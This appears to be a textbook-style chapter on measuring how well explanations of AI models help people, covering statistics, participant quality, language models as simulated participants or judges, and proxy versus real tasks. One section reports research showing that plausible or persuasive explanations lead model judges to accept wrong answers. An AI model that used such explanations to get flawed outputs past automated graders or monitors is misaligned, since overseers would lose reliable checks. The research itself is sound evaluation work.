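If 50 people guess, about one will get at least 15 of 20 right by luck, so a single high scorer doesn't show that the group did better than chance. But in Baer and colleagues' 100% group, 23 people got at least 16 right, whereas guessing would produce an average of 0.3 such people.

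If every participant guessed on 20 items, the standard deviation of their scores would be about √(.5 × .5/20) = .112. The standard deviation in the 55% group was .125, so luck could account for most of the differences between those participants.

An average score doesn't show whether an explanation helped everyone a little or a few people a lot. Suppose people score 50% without explanations. Explanation A raises everyone's chance of getting each item right to 60%. Explanation B teaches a quarter of the participants the rule, so they score 90%, while the rest keep guessing and score 50%. Both groups average 60%, but the designer of A has to make the explanation clearer for everyone, while the designer of B has to find out why it didn't help three quarters of the participants.

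B is also harder to detect. Its scores have a standard deviation of about .20, compared with .11 for A, so by the formula above a study of B needs about 33 people per group instead of 16. A paper should therefore show every participant's score and report how many people passed a threshold, also because no single number describes such a group. Researchers should choose the threshold in advance, since the share of "learners" depends on it.

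### Ratings and coded answers

Ratings have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Suppose ten people rate explanation A and all choose "agree" (4 points). Ten others rate explanation B, and six choose "strongly agree" (5) while four choose "neutral" (3). B has the higher average, 4.2 against 4.0. But if the step from "neutral" to "agree" is twice as big as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", the points should be 3, 5 and 6, and A has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.8.

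The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the ratings. In this example, it would use the fact that 60% of the time, a person who rated B gives a higher rating than a person who rated A. When each person rates several explanations, an ordinal mixed-effects model also treats the ratings as ordered, and it includes random effects. Many researchers instead treat ratings as ordinary numbers, as Narayanan and colleagues did with their ten-point scale. This is usually harmless, and on five-point items the Mann–Whitney test and the ordinary t-test have similar power. The choice matters most when the answers cluster at the ends of the scale or split into two groups.

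Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between two coders, depends on how common each category of answer is. Two coders in Baer and colleagues' study sorted 200 descriptions of the classifier's rule into correct, incorrect and none. They agreed on 86.5%, which gave a kappa of .745. They also marked whether each answer described only the heatmap, and agreed on 97%, but kappa rose only to .841. Few answers were of that kind, so two people who mostly answered "no" would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance:

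κ = (.97 − .81) / (1 − .81) ≈ .84

If half the answers had been of that kind, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of .94. A paper should therefore report the raw agreement and the size of each category along with kappa. For ordered scores, such as 0 to 2 points for naming the rule, a weighted kappa is better, because ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 2.

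### Several tests at once

If explanations have no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − .95⁵ ≈ 23%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five p-values must be at or below .01. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/5, the next with .05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

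Baer and colleagues ran five comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, reasoning that each answers a distinct question. That is reasonable for a reader who cares about only one of them, but less so for the claim of a threshold, which combines several. However, the three significant drops had p-values of .006 or less, so all of them remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Narayanan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons across all their experiments. Their table has 30 tests, which lowers the significance threshold to about .0017. In the meals setting, longer explanations reduced accuracy with a p-value of .0037, which would have been significant on its own but was not after the correction. Correcting for so many tests also makes real effects easier to miss, so it's better to name one or two main outcomes and label the rest as exploratory.

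### Inattentive participants and language models

All this assumes that people read the explanations and answer for themselves. Online studies usually include attention checks, such as an item that tells people to select "disagree". Levy and colleagues used three, and 80 of 84 people passed. But participants can now have a language model write their answers, and language models pass such checks easily.

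Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated how often survey participants use language models by surveying 250 people about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a language model, who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every open question. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These participants are only suspected of using a language model, and some on Mechanical Turk may have ticked "yes" at random when asked whether they had. Even so, the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

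Answers that don't depend on the explanation reduce its measured effect. If 8% of answers are like this, a true difference shrinks to 92% of its size, and the study needs 1/.92² = 1.18 times as many people, or 59 per group instead of 50. At 83.7%, it needs nearly 38 times as many. If participants also paste the explanation into the language model, the effect could grow, but it would measure what the language model learned from the explanation. Open questions such as "What rule do you think the model follows?" are probably the most affected.

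Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers from language models. The most experienced had noticed them more often, so others may have missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI on the survey itself.

Of the 44, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's data, however, the people they flagged took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others, although the difference was not significant. A minimum completion time would therefore have caught few of them. Other measures had mixed results:

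- Comprehension questions. Only 67.4% of flagged participants answered one correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Language models can answer it, so the flagged people were perhaps clicking through the multiple-choice questions themselves.
- Open attention checks. Asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of flagged participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". This can raise a suspicion but not settle it.
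- Blocking copy and paste. On Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of people then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin advise against it and prefer to record what people paste.
- Asking people not to use AI. On Prolific, the number flagged fell from 4 of 50 to none of 50.

Xu and Malkin report a p-value of .970 for that last comparison after correcting for all their other tests. Without the correction, the p-value is about .12, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about 19 points, so the result isn't strong evidence that asking doesn't work. They still recommend asking because it has no downside.

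### Exclusions and preregistration

Researchers then have to decide what to do with suspect answers. Of the 44 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 25 had excluded suspect answers and six had kept them without special treatment. Either choice can change a result, so researchers have to set the rule before they collect data.

An exclusion rule should also never be based on the outcome. Suppose everyone in a study guesses on 20 two-way choices, and the researcher removes people who scored below 10 because they "can't have been trying". The remaining guessers average 57.5% correct, so the explanation seems to work. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this by basing their exclusions on practice questions. Reporting the analysis with and without exclusions shows how much the results depend on them.

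Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) includes a checklist of 20 questions for human evaluations, adapted from a datasheet by Shimorina and Belz. They cover, among other things, the statistical power, the evaluators and their training, the quality checks and how the researchers will process the responses. For a study of the bank's explanations, a plan might specify:

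- Main outcome: simulation accuracy on 20 applications, with one score per person
- Comparison: real explanations against placebo explanations, in a two-sided 5% test
- Sample: 64 people per group, and no more after that
- Margin: a difference under .10 counts as too small to matter
- Exclusions: anyone who fails the comprehension check twice, before assignment to a group
- Exploratory: ratings and written descriptions of the rule

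Both Baer and colleagues and Levy and colleagues preregistered their studies. In the heatmap study, no participant met the exclusion criteria, so readers can be sure that nobody was excluded because of their answers. Researchers who preregister can still run exploratory analyses, but readers can tell which analyses were planned.

The limit on the sample matters because a researcher who gets a p-value of .059 may be tempted to recruit a few more people and test again. A researcher who tests after every 20 people up to 100, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Testing early is fine if the plan allows for it and sets a stricter significance threshold. With five tests, a threshold of about .016 for each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

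## Using language models in place of participants

A study with 64 people per group costs money, can take weeks and compares only a few kinds of explanation. A language model can answer the same questions in seconds. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used one in *ConSim* to compare methods that explain text classifiers through concepts. They tested 24,560 combinations of data, classifier, explanation and other settings for about $7. At 20 predictions per combination, that is 491,200 predictions, which would take people about 4,100 hours at 30 seconds each.

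Language models replace people in three roles. In a study of the bank's loan model, they would work like this:

- A simulator reads explanations of past decisions and predicts what the loan model will decide about new applications.
- A model judge reads an explanation and rates it, or decides whether the output it supports is right.
- A simulated participant answers a questionnaire as if it were a particular person, such as a 40-year-old nurse whom the bank refused.

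### Predicting the explained model's outputs

Researchers automated this task before they used language models for it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced SimEvals, which use ordinary machine-learning models called agents. The researcher starts from a use case, meaning a question that the explanation should help people answer. The paper covers three:

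- What will the model's output be?
- Would the output rise if a certain feature increased?
- Did the model's training data contain a systematic error, such as missing values replaced by the average?

For each kind of explanation, the researcher trains an agent on many examples of the question, the explanation and the right answer, then tests it on new examples. Higher accuracy means that the explanation contains more information relevant to the question.

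SimEvals are meant to screen explanations before a user study, not to replace one. When the agents' accuracy differed clearly between two explanations, people's did too, but the paper advises against drawing conclusions from small differences. An agent can also use information that people can't. For example, Arora and colleagues' participants couldn't add up a linear model's many word weights, but an algorithm can, so an agent would probably have predicted that model very well.

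A language model reads an explanation as text, as a person does, and needs no special training. ConSim gives it a forward simulation task in three phases:

1. Introduction. The simulator gets a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. Learning. It gets 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts behind each output.
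3. Test. It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations, to avoid label leakage.

The classifier is wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always names the true class should score about .5.

#### High scores without any explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new classifiers and simulators. They kept the concept explanations and added feature attributions and rationales, which here are reasons written by a separate small language model. The ranking of the concept methods was broadly the same, with similar methods at the top and the same two at the bottom.

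But the explanations made little difference. With three of the four simulators, concepts raised scores by about one to three points. Feature attributions reliably helped one simulator, and rationales helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without.

Simulators that saw only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations, still scored above .7 on several datasets. Even if such a simulator matched every correct output, it would also have to match 40% of the classifier's errors to score that high:

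0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70

The simulator had never seen one of those errors. The likely reason is that the simulator and classifier get the same ambiguous texts wrong. Balanced test items can fail with people in the same way. On film reviews, the simulators did the classification task themselves. Given only the class names, they named the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but all of them matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews.

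The content of the explanation hardly seemed to matter either. In one test, the classifier sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method's main concept for "dentist" was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", listed as evidence against the class. The average score was .712 with both. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered scores.

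#### Hiding the class names

ConSim also has a version that replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0". A simulator can't classify a biography as "Class_0" from general knowledge, so it has to learn the label's meaning from the examples and explanations.

Poché and colleagues show that hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. They added a trivial explanation that uses the class names as concepts, so the explanation for Class_0 might be "surgeon". It gives the label's meaning but no information about how the classifier works. Yet it beat the best real concept method by .022 and no explanation by .138. When the class names were visible, it beat no explanation by only .002.

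Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since "operates on patients" gives away "surgeon" just as well. People would presumably use the same clue, so a human study with hidden class names needs this baseline too.

The paper makes five recommendations:

- Include more of the classifier's errors. If it is wrong on 80% of the test texts, always naming the true class scores only .2.
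- Include a baseline that leaks the class names, to see whether the real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are easily confused, such as anger and annoyance.

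Poché and colleagues caution that their evidence doesn't prove that simulators ignore explanations. The explanations may have contained little useful information. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by inventing a classifier and giving the simulator an explanation that states its rule. For example, if a simulator reads that a bank refuses everyone from one postcode but still predicts the bank's decisions from income, it isn't using the explanation.

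The simulators were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but they are also better at solving the task directly, so they could be more likely to take that shortcut.

### Rating explanations and outputs

Researchers often have a language model grade another model's answers, which tend to come with explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how these explanations affect the grades. Their 14 judges were multimodal models, which process images as well as text. The main test used GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. Of these answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong.

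The image, question and answer stayed the same while the explanation varied. It could be a plain justification, the reasoning text that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with the answer, or an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques. The judges then chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The table shows how often they rejected an answer, averaged over the judges:

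| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning text | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time when given a plausible explanation.

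Judges could be accepting more wrong answers because they had become worse at telling right from wrong, or because they had become more lenient. Signal detection theory separates the two:

discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a point on the normal curve, and a lower criterion means the judge is more willing to accept an answer. For the averages in the table, a plain justification raises discrimination only from 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues did the calculation for each judge and also found a clear shift towards acceptance but no clear change in discrimination. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers, so a paper that reports only accuracy would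 miss the shift.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers with explanations than without. Telling judges to decide conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the benefit varied a lot between models.

No people did this task, so the study doesn't show that people would judge better. In HIVE, people believed about 60% of wrong outputs. But people and models seem to respond to explanations differently. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, an argument for a correct answer made it seem less plausible to people, while the model judges became more willing to accept correct answers. Placebo explanations made people trust Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app, whereas generic text with no content made the model judges slightly less willing to accept an answer. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a researcher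 who tested placebos only on models might wrongly conclude that they don't increase people's trust.

The judges rated answers, which is different from rating whether an explanation gives good reasons. For either purpose, it is safer to have the judge give a verdict on the output before seeing the explanation, and to report results for right and wrong outputs separately.

### Playing a survey participant

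The best evidence for simulated participants comes from an archive of 70 preregistered US survey experiments with 119,330 participants, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They had a language model simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond, then compared the simulated answers across conditions. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of .85 between GPT-4's simulated effects and the real ones, and human forecasters did no better.

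A high correlation means that the simulation tends to put effects in the right order, but it can still get their size wrong. If every simulated effect were three times too large, the correlation would be perfect. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), which tested whether a language model could make news seem less biased to readers, reported two effects that were about three times as large in simulated participants as in people. The effect on perceived bias was −0.48 for simulated participants and −0.17 for people, and the effect on how comprehensive the news seemed was 0.34 for simulated participants and 0.11 for people.

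With an error like this, a sample-size calculation based on −0.48 would give about an eighth of the participants needed to detect −0.17, assuming equal variances.

The broadest comparison from 2026 is less favourable. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 published studies on ten models and scored 45 hypotheses about human behaviour, all with some support from later studies of people. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size, usually too large. Overall, about a quarter of the simulated results had the right direction and roughly the right size.

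In one of the studies, people preferred a sure option for gains and a risky one for losses, but the models often preferred the sure option in both cases. In another, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves, while the typical gap in the simulations was 0.63 points.

Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement for 15 hypotheses and reduced it for 15. Adding age, gender and occupation helped slightly, and a detailed life story made no difference on average. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may do better. But many of the studies are famous, so their results were probably in the models' training data, which should have made them easier to reproduce.

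An experiment on explanations would be new to the model, and its conditions may differ by only a few words, such as "postcode" in one and "low income" in another. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models don't react as people do to small changes in wording that alter the meaning. If that holds for explanations, simulated participants are least reliable for the comparisons a single-property study depends on.

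### Checking models against people

Researchers can find out whether a model can replace people in a particular study by running both on part of it. But comparing their average answers can be misleading, as Huang (2026) found in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, which studied conversations with a chatbot. Real users objected to 20.5% of replies that challenged something they had said and to 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. A simulated user based on the model GPT-6 Luna objected to 27.1% of each kind. Its average was too high, but the more serious problem, which the average doesn't show, is that it objected no more often to challenges than to endorsements.

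Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Huang tested on 200 of the conversations, by contrast objected far too often. It objected to 50.0% of challenges and 33.0% of endorsements, compared with 21.4% and 9.4% for the real users. However, the difference between the two conditions was 17 points, close to the 12 points for real users.

Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. Luna objected to 21% of the challenges that another language model had judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect. Real users objected to 19% and 24%, respectively. Like the simulators that classified film reviews themselves, Luna checked the facts instead of responding as the person would have. These results are tentative because language models also labelled the conversations, and users were not randomly assigned to challenges or endorsements.

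For the bank's explanations, a check might produce these accuracies:

| Explanation | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Placebo | 65% | 65% | 79% |
| Real | 78% | 66% | 92% |
| Wrong | 57% | 64% | 71% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 79% |

Model A has the same average as people, but the explanations hardly affect it. Model B's average is 14 points too high, but the real explanation adds 17 points for it and 18 for people, and the effects of the other explanations are similarly close. Only Model B would be useful for comparing further explanations.

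The procedure is as follows:

1. Before collecting data, choose a few conditions that people and models will both see. Include a placebo and a wrong explanation, because a model that responds to everything can look good if every explanation in the check is helpful.
2. Give people and several models the same items and instructions.
3. Subtract the score without explanations from each of the other scores, separately for people and for each model, and compare the differences.
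4. If a model's differences match people's, use it to screen the remaining explanations.
5. Test the most promising explanations on people before claiming that they help people.

Screening can also discard an explanation that would have helped people but not the model. To estimate how often this happens, the experimenter should test a few low-ranked explanations on people as well.

The human part of the check has to be as large as an ordinary study. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of .173, as in Baer and colleagues' plan, the estimated effect of an explanation has a margin of error of about seven points either way. A check of that size is too small to show whether a model's effects are off by five points. Running the model 10,000 times doesn't help, because that only makes the estimate of the model's own effects more precise.

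A good match between a model and people in one study may not carry over to another task or a new version of the model. Hong and Roth gave people and models the same prediction task. Explanations helped the models far more than the people, though only the models could decline to answer.

### Piloting with models

Simulated participants can be useful even if their answers are wrong. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) use them to find badly worded questions. Their tool creates 50 simulated people with different backgrounds, has each take the draft questionnaire, and searches their written reasoning for different interpretations of the same question.

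One draft asked how often people had come across content made with AI. Some simulated participants chose "rarely" because they thought they were bad at spotting such content, while others chose "often" because they thought they were good at it. The question didn't separate how much of this content people see from how much they recognise. The tool suggested asking about content that people *believed* was made with AI. A question that readers can plausibly interpret in different ways needs rewriting, whether those readers are people or language models.

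The simulated reasoning led to more new criticisms, and better ones, than pilot studies with people did, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies also found it useful. In a study of explanations, a pilot like this might reveal that "Did you understand the explanation?" can refer to the wording or to the reason for the refusal. It might also have revealed the error in Hong and Roth's instructions, where one line assigned the explanation to the wrong question.

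A simulated run can also expose faults in the procedure. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns the description of a study into a program and runs it from the first instruction to the final analysis, with language models as the participants. Before paying anyone, an experimenter could discover that the placebo group sees the real explanation on one screen, or that the analysis script can't handle a skipped question.

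### When a model is the reader

Sometimes the intended reader of an explanation is a model. A company might have one language model check another's reasoning text before a payment goes through, or use a model judge to grade answers during training. In these cases, a study with people would be a proxy for testing the explanation on the model. For such uses, Cai and colleagues' result is a measured fault in a kind of system that researchers already use, regardless of how people would have responded.

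Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their paper on executable studies. Researchers who use simulated participants to draw conclusions about people have to show that the simulated responses correspond to those of real people. When researchers are studying the AI's behaviour, a difference from people is itself a finding.

The test still has to use the model that will read the explanations, with the same instructions and the same access to other information. When Cai and colleagues gave judges a plain justification, the change in how often they rejected wrong answers ranged from a 40-point drop to a 10-point rise, so one judge's result is a poor guide to how another will behave.

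A good result with a model reader doesn't show that an explanation suits people. For example, DeepSeek's original reasoning texts were good training material for other models, but Bhambri and colleagues' participants found them hard to follow. If both a model and a loan officer will read the bank's explanations, the bank has to test the explanations on both.

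## From one measured property to a claim about interpretability

Suppose the bank's study went well. Applicants who read the explanations predicted 78% of the loan model's decisions on changed applications, compared with 65% in the placebo group. The bank would now like to announce that its model is interpretable. For that to follow, four things have to be true, and each needs its own evidence:

| What has to be true | Evidence | How it can fail while the rest hold |
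|---|---|---|
| The score measures understanding | Test items without label leakage or shortcuts | Every explanation contains the word "refused", and people copy it |
| The result holds for other inputs and people | New inputs and new participants | All the test applications were for small loans, and the model has a different rule for large ones |
| The explanation is faithful | A test on the model itself | The explanation is "low income". A broker who uses it to warn clients is right about 80 out of 100, but the model goes by postcode |
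| Understanding helps in the real task | A study of that task | Loan officers know the postcode rule, but they are busy and accept whatever the model recommends |

Being fairly sure of each is not enough. If the bank is 80% sure of each of the four, and the risks are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

A study of agreement gives weaker support for a claim about interpretability than a prediction test does, because agreement doesn't check whether an explanation is faithful. Prediction tests partially check this, since a false explanation leads to some wrong predictions.

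### From a score to the model

Even a clean prediction score measures only one ability. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants could predict the classifier's outputs but could not describe its rule.

A result may also not hold for other inputs. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested heatmaps from an algorithm called LRP. The heatmaps helped participants learn about some image features that the classifier responds to, but barely helped them predict its output for new images. If participants had answered questions only about those features, the heatmaps would have seemed much more useful.

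Other people may react differently too. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people similar examples to explain a classifier of handwritten digits, using both familiar digits and digits from the script of Kannada, an Indian language. Response times differed sharply between the two sets of digits, as did opinions about whether the explanations helped. A bank that tests its explanations on its own staff therefore can't assume that applicants will respond the same way.

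As for faithfulness, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some heatmap methods depend on neither the model nor the patterns in its training data. One check is to scramble the model's internal numbers and make the heatmap again. If the new heatmap looks the same, the original can't have been showing what the model had learned.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

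The last step, from understanding to the real task, has the most direct evidence against it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same explanations in a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for the real use, and in a decision task.

Both tasks used 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. It gave two kinds of explanation:

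- Examples: four other plates that the AI considered similar
- Ingredients: a list of the main foods that the AI had recognised

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true answer and the explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who got explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the study.

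| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's trust and preferences reversed between the tasks. In the decision task, they preferred the explanations that made them worse at catching the AI's errors. A company that chose explanations by these ratings would have picked ingredient lists, and its users would have followed more bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and reported the same main results.

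The evidence against prediction tasks is weaker than the evidence against ratings. Accuracy was equal for the two kinds of explanation in the proxy task and nearly equal overall in the decision task. The AI was right on three quarters of the plates, and weighting the table's figures accordingly gives an overall accuracy of about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredients. The only difference that didn't show up in the proxy task was in how well people caught the AI's errors.

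Which explanation is better also depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, people would decide better with examples if the AI were right less than 83% of the time, and with ingredient lists if it were right more often. That threshold is rough, because the three-point difference when the AI was right could easily be chance.

The proxy task was also a poor test of prediction. Participants knew the true answer, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75%, well above the 64% that participants achieved. A test with balanced items and a round without explanations might have predicted the decisions better. Even the decision task was a simplification, because participants were not going to eat the food.

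Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed between the tasks because people paid different amounts of attention to the explanations. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict what it will do, but they can make a decision by taking its advice without reading the explanation. In an interview study that fits this idea, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them look harder at the explanations. Eight preferred the examples, as in the proxy task. But the group was small and mostly graduate students, so the preference could also have come from who took part.

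The explanations seem to have helped overall. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. The six-point gain from explanations is less certain than its p-value of .02 suggests, because the comparison group had 19 people and the published statistics imply that the analysis treated all 2,016 answers as independent.

### Three ways of ranking heatmaps

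If ratings, tests of ability and computed metrics all favoured the same method, a researcher could use just the cheapest measure. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, applied all three measures to heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, a method whose maps look like outlines of the important parts of a picture.

The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw heatmaps from one method. For each of 12 classes, such as ostriches, they saw three pictures with heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of pictures in that class the classifier gets right, and predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

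| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed metrics on which it came first | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

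None of the differences in satisfaction or trust was significant. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps estimated the classifier's accuracy best and predicted single pictures significantly better than people who saw LIME, but Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics. With every method, people predicted single pictures little better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. It's unclear whether any method helped, because every group saw heatmaps.

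Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its presentation. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none. Kares and colleagues point this out, though they note that the original picture always appeared just above the heatmap. A comparison of whole methods still can't rule out an effect of presentation.

Whether Guided Backpropagation ranks first depends on the metrics used. It came first on two of the three faithfulness metrics, and Grad-CAM came first on the other. Two earlier studies that used different metrics found Grad-CAM best.

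Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on classes whose heatmaps had better scores. For some methods, they did on two metrics: Deletion, which tests faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels, and the share of the colour that falls on the object. Several other metrics showed the opposite. For example, people with Grad-CAM and LIME did better when the heatmaps changed more in response to small changes in the picture, even though stability is considered desirable. These results are shaky because the analysis made 21 comparisons over the same 12 classes and did not allow for differences between classes, so one unusual class could have produced several of them.

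The wider literature on heatmaps isn't much more encouraging. According to the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), other kinds of explanation usually did better than heatmaps in studies that compared them. In one medical study it covers, heatmaps alone did not make diagnoses more accurate, but heatmaps combined with the AI's predictions and scores did.

### What wrong explanations do to decisions

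Another way to study the last link is to give people bad explanations and see whether their decisions suffer. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 136 people identify 12 birds. Participants named the species, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and three of the explanations in each group were incorrect. Some people read a description such as "yellow belly, black stripes", and others saw the three most similar pictures.

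A test of bird knowledge split the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. The table shows how many birds the non-experts identified after seeing the AI's answer:

| Explanation | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 82 of 168 (49%) | 72 of 168 (43%) |
| Similar pictures | 74 of 150 (49%) | 55 of 150 (37%) |

Incorrect explanations, especially incorrect pictures, seem to have hurt the non-experts. However, the correct and incorrect explanations came with different birds. If the AI explained unusual-looking birds badly, those birds may also have been harder to identify.

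Correct explanations made experts more likely to abandon a right first answer when the AI was wrong. Experts kept their answer only 29% of the time with correct pictures, compared with 57% with incorrect ones.

The reason is that Morrison and colleagues define a correct explanation as one that fits the species the AI named. If the AI wrongly says "Orange-crowned Warbler" and shows three Orange-crowned Warblers, the explanation counts as correct, even though it makes the wrong answer more convincing. Three pictures of other species count as incorrect, but an expert can tell from them that something is wrong. They may even be faithful to the model, because software chose them by their similarity to the photograph, and a mixed set could mean that the AI had trouble identifying the bird. So the study shows the effect of explanations that don't support the AI's output, but not of explanations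 that misrepresent the model.

In a study by Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025), as Baer and colleagues describe it, people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI that gave text explanations. Incorrect explanations led to worse joint decisions, and people also did worse when they later classified buildings on their own. A study that measured performance only while the AI was helping would miss this later harm.

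Neither study can show whether people misunderstood the AI. Baer and colleagues point out that worse decisions may come from changes in trust or in how much people rely on the AI. If a bank's loan officers make worse decisions when given explanations, the bank would need more than a decision study to find out why.

### Why test single properties at all

A good score on one property guarantees little, but Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* that comparing whole methods in the real task teaches researchers very little, because they don't learn why one method won. Hase and Bansal had the most success with Prototype explanations in counterfactual simulation, while LIME did best in a later study with simulated users. Researchers can't tell from the two rankings alone which result applies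 to a new task.

Testing one property at a time can show why explanations fail. Suppose loan officers catch no more errors with the bank's explanations than without them. If making the explanations more faithful helps but shortening them doesn't, the bank knows to work on faithfulness.

Results about single properties also accumulate, because they stay useful when methods change. A finding that each extra rule slows readers by three or four seconds applies to any method that produces rules, including future ones, whereas a finding that LIME beat Anchor loses most of its value once a better method replaces both.

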